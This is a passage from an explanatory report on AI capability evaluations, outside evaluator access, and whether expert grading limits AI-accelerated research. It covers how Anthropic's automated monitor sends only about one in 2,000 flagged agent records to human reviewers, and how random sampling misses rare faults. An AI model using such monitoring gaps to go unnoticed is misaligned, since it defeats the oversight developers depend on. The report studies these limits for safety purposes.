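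METR's tests had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. The model succeeded on over 80% of the tasks, so METR could estimate its time horizon only roughly, at about 12 hours with an upper limit of 60 hours. One forecast from early 2026 is that, if progress continues at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark built in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

Harder tests would postpone the problem, but they need human baselines, which cost more as tasks get longer, and models may saturate the tests before they are finished. Unsolved scientific problems can't saturate in the same way because they have no set maximum score. But they test discovery better than they test whether a model could guide a novice, and few of them resemble the tasks that worry developers.

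Expert judgement doesn't saturate, since an expert can always ask a harder question, but it has other weaknesses. The staff of an AI company know its models well, but outsiders have good reason to discount their opinion of their own employer's product. Outside specialists are more independent but may have used the model for only a few hours. Both groups also find it hard to say how far a model is below a threshold, which a test score can at least suggest. When experts disagree, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the minority, even if only one expert in ten doesn't think a model is safe.

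Saturation weakens the argument less when other evidence supports the same conclusion. Outside readers who accept Anthropic's verdicts often do so partly because they expect each model to resemble the previous one. That expectation has mostly held, but it would fail if ability jumped suddenly, which is the case thresholds are meant to catch.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers can apply stronger safeguards without waiting for a panel of experts to settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*).

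Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a similar decision. The company couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1, restricting access to advanced biological research functions even though it had concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Those restrictions would offer some protection if the experts were wrong about CB-2.

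Precautionary safeguards also reduce the need for expert work. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense when experts are scarce, because another month of trials would change little about how the company releases the model.

The burden of precaution depends on the safeguards it requires. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, so biologists and security researchers lose access or have to apply for it. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters stop some benign work, and it accepts this for a wider safety margin. The burden is much greater if the only adequate safeguard is not to release the model. A developer in that position has a strong commercial reason to ask for firmer evidence, which will probably have to come from experts.

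A company that, as a precaution, classes every new model as CB-1 no longer has to wait for expert judgement at that threshold, but it still needs it to decide whether a model has reached CB-2. Nearly all the useful evidence then concerns CB-2, where the automated tests are weakest and the suitable experts are rarest. Filters on a public product also don't limit what the developer's own staff or software agents can do with the model before release.

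### What outside evaluators get to see

Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR also assessed whether the model could automate AI research. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, METR calls its assessment preliminary. It had access to the model for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own and didn't try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

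In ten business days, or about 80 working hours, one full-time expert working at the pace of GDPval's graders could judge 44 outputs, provided the model had already produced them. But more graders wouldn't help METR watch a model work on a project that takes several weeks. METR's main conclusion was that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't reliably automate such projects, because it was still below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement.

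For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's card contains no comparable outside review of the verdict. Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded some of the automated tests, but Anthropic interpreted the evidence they supplied. An outside reviewer with access to all the ratings and transcripts could check that interpretation, the part of the process that depends most on opinion, in much less time than new trials would take.

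In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators* in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are people from independent organisations who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could start while a model is still in training, instead of waiting for a ten-day window with a nearly finished version. They might also see evidence companies don't make public, such as many of Anthropic's measurements of how much AI speeds up the company's research.

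Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after that call. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested it before release. Both had already worked on Mythos 5.1, so their involvement alone isn't evidence that access has improved. A longer testing period would be better evidence, as would an outside evaluator's public statement that it had seen everything it asked for. Embedded evaluators would also have to find chemists and virologists for the questions they can't judge themselves, and those specialists would need time with each new model.

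## Whether expert grading limits the pace of AI research

Specialists need days or weeks to judge a new model, and AI agents now do much of the work of building the next one. If agents keep getting faster and specialists don't, expert grading could end up setting the pace of AI research. The argument has four premises:

1. AI research needs evaluation, because researchers have to find out whether a change made a model better.
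2. Some of that evaluation needs expert graders.
3. Experts need as much time as before, however fast the models become.
4. The research can't continue until the experts have finished.

If all four hold, grading puts a ceiling on how much AI can speed up research.

### What one slow step costs

Suppose a research cycle lasts *T* days, *g* of them go on expert grading, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. Then:

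**speed-up = T / (g + (T − g) / s)**

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a 60-day cycle includes ten days of expert grading. If AI speeds up the other 50 days of work tenfold, that work takes five days and the whole cycle takes 15, a fourfold gain. Even if the other work took no time, the ten days of grading would remain, so the gain could not exceed sixfold. Halving the grading to five days as well gives a ten-day cycle, a sixfold gain, and raises the maximum gain to twelvefold.

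| Days of grading | Speed of the other work | Length of the cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | As before | 60 days | 1 |
| 10 | 10 times faster | 15 days | 4 |
| 10 | 100 times faster | 10.5 days | 5.7 |
| 5 | As before | 55 days | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 times faster | 10 days | 6 |
| 5 | 100 times faster | 5.5 days | 10.9 |

In the original cycle, halving the grading saves only 8% of the time, so a developer has little reason to do it. Once the other work is ten times faster, halving the grading saves a third of the time.

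The formula assumes that graders are free when the work arrives. Suppose four teams share one group of graders, who take ten days to grade each team's results and can handle only one team at a time. At the old pace, the graders are busy for 40 days out of every 60. At the new pace, each team needs them every 15 days, but grading all four teams' results still takes 40 days. Each cycle therefore takes 40 days, which is a 1.5-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Three more groups of graders would restore the fourfold gain, but adding more would not increase it further while each verdict takes ten days.

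Grading may not be the only slow step. If 20 of the other 50 days are a training run that can't run faster on the available chips, speeding up the remaining 30 days tenfold shortens the cycle to 33 days, a 1.8-fold speedup. Removing expert grading as well would raise the speedup to only 2.6-fold.

### How well the premises hold

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), writing evaluations is one of several steps that all have to go right before a model improves. But software does much of the evaluating. Researchers often track *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which a computer calculates without anyone reading the model's output. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between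 2019 and 2026.

Whether experts are necessary depends on what researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with changes that are cheap to verify, such as making a model run faster, than with expensive ones, such as redesigning its architecture. Most of the cost of testing an architecture is probably computing, so a result can be expensive to verify even if no expert reads it. Experts are needed when researchers want a model to write better legal memos or research papers, or when a company has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

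The premise that expert time stays the same is only partly true. Experts don't read any faster when the model they grade writes faster, and longer outputs take longer to judge. But model graders can do some of the reading, as in *Into the Unknown*, where the AI judge needed 28 minutes for a paper that had taken an agent 14 hours. When the model grader is no better than the model it grades, statistical correction can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. Halving it would correspond to the five-day rows in the table if grading time fell in proportion. Assisted grading could reduce the time each verdict takes, though it has sometimes made verdicts worse.

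A developer can continue research while experts grade, have them grade only a sample of the outputs, or do without them. The premise that research must wait for the experts is therefore the weakest part of the argument that expert grading limits the pace of AI research.

### Carrying on while the experts read

In the example, a team could start its next cycle as soon as its five days of research are over. By the time the experts deliver their verdict ten days later, the team will have finished two more cycles. If the verdict is bad and the later work built on the faulty result, the team has to discard both. If experts reject a share *r* of the results, the average time per result is:

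**days per result = research + r × grading**

The wait now causes a delay only when the experts reject a result. With a rejection rate of 10%, the average falls from 15 days to six, and the gain over the original cycle rises from fourfold to tenfold. But the developer needs a second group of graders, because a new result arrives every five days. The developer also throws away about one cycle in six, along with the computing that went into it.

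OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily computing can move to other work. After early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run the model. In the following week, the computing used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that computing for other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Security rules caused this delay, but researchers could respond in the same way when waiting for expert grades. The figures don't show whether the replacement work was as valuable.

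A grading delay can also matter when no chips are idle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as a loop with a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If a company lets its researchers use a new AI model only after experts have approved it, the grading time is part of that delay. People can remain heavily involved in the paper's loop, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

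Carrying on before the experts finish grading is unsafe when the next step can't be undone. Although a team can discard two cycles of research, a company can't recall a dangerous model once other people have downloaded it. The experts' ten days of grading therefore delay the release of a downloadable model by ten days.

### Grading only a sample

People do only a small share of the review when Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 flagged records, go to people. If each took half an hour to read, those 50 would take 25 hours a week, while all the flagged records would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of 1,250 people. These reviewers look for misbehaviour rather than judge the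 quality of research, but reading every research result would also require too many reviewers.

Grading only a sample leaves uncertainty, especially about rare faults. Suppose agents produce 400 results, eight of them with a serious fault, and experts read 20 at random. There is a 66% chance that the sample contains none of the eight. Choosing the most suspicious results first, as Anthropic does, should catch more faults if the automated system ranks them well. But experts also need to read some of the results that looked fine, or they won't know what the system misses.

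A sample saves many hours of work, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a verdict on any paper the experts do read.

### Doing without the experts

The best evidence on what happens when checking can't keep up comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44. After adjusting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimated that using AI multiplied the number of changes per developer by about 1.5.

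The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before. Most of the additional code received either an approval without comment or no human review.

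Human review could have slowed this company down, but the company let review become less thorough instead, with little visible harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The results also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI. And in software, automatic tests catch some of what reviewers miss, while legal memos and research plans have no such tests.

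AI reviewers can recover part of the loss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of the company's automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, and the reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release.

### What the published figures measure

Reports on the automation of AI research contain many figures about human involvement, and few of them concern grading.

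| Source | Main finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People intervened in over half of agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks | Steering during the work |
| Mint | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Who does the work |
| He and colleagues | The load per code reviewer doubled | Checking finished code |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI's effect on research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration | The strength of the feedback loop |

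#### OpenAI's interventions

OpenAI's figure covers six months of tasks that would each take a person four to eight hours. Redirecting an agent halfway through a task takes a researcher's time, but it isn't grading finished work. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, which are the most likely to need an expert grader. The true amount of human work per task could therefore be higher than OpenAI's figure.

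#### Anthropic's automation index

The index uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for fully autonomous work. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 4 work rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

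When a task moves from level 3 to level 4, people steer it less but may spend just as long checking the result. The index doesn't record that time. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders may soon be able to check those ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

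Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The same objection applies to the bottleneck argument, since a sixfold ceiling on the speedup would still allow research to go much faster than today.

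#### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their rough calibration, making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. The acceleration can sustain itself only if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

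Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

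Their calculation shows why a fixed grading step would matter, although it doesn't measure grading itself. At 15% per point, productivity would have to rise ninefold over 16 points and almost 90-fold over 32. If ten days of grading capped the gain at sixfold, productivity would fall below the required level before the first 16 points were over. A developer could still get more out of each cycle by running more experiments in parallel, as long as the experts didn't have to read all the results.

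### The case that human checking becomes scarce

At Anthropic, "human code review has become a new bottleneck" now that staff produce more code with AI. The company expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

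By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human research labour. If it takes an hour to check a day of agent work, a researcher needs about three hours a day for checking. If agents did eight days of work for every researcher-day, checking would fill an eight-hour working day.

Judgement also seems to be the part of research that AI does worst. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected both papers because of basic faults in their methods. Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with its researchers' decisions in 127 cases where the researchers had made a good choice, and Claude's suggestion was better in only about 20% of them.

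Gains from easily measured work may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that both use computing, where AI improves only one. As that process needs less computing, the other accounts for nearly all the computing used, and further improvements to the first hardly help. Some processes also have a limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. After quick progress on measurable problems, researchers may be left with the ones that need human judgement.

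### The case that measurable signals are enough

Much AI research already does without expert graders. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks, so a timer and those checks are enough to measure progress. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training wouldn't speed up 52-fold.

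Agents can also do more open-ended research if someone gives them a score to aim for. In one Anthropic project, the agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but they didn't have to approve each experiment.

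Developers can sometimes use the outcomes of finished work to score a model's judgement, instead of hiring more expert graders. Anthropic found 129 points in past research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged which choice was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. The test favours the models because it includes only cases where the researcher could have done better.

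Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great ideas are rare. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people might need to do only a small part of the work. If that part is 5% and the rest becomes almost instant, research could go up to twenty times faster, far more than the fourfold gain that staff reported.

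This case is strong for training efficiency, coding and parts of mathematics, and weaker elsewhere. The agents' method for supervising a stronger model didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so its high score on the small problem overstated its practical value. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in skills that are easy to verify and be much slower in others. They add that progress in the easily verified skills might also improve the others, for example if it led to models that learn from far fewer examples.

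Expert grading is therefore more likely to affect what AI research improves than to stop it from accelerating. Developers have many ways to continue without expert grades, and strong commercial reasons to do so. Expert grading most limits decisions that have to wait for it, such as whether to release a potentially dangerous model. A company can still release the model without waiting, but it then accepts a risk that it hasn't measured.

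None of the published figures show how often research waits for a grade. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that average review time rose roughly 12% when developers adopted AI, but they measured reviews of code. A laboratory could settle much of the question by recording when each research result is ready, when an expert grades it, and whether anyone had to stop work in between.
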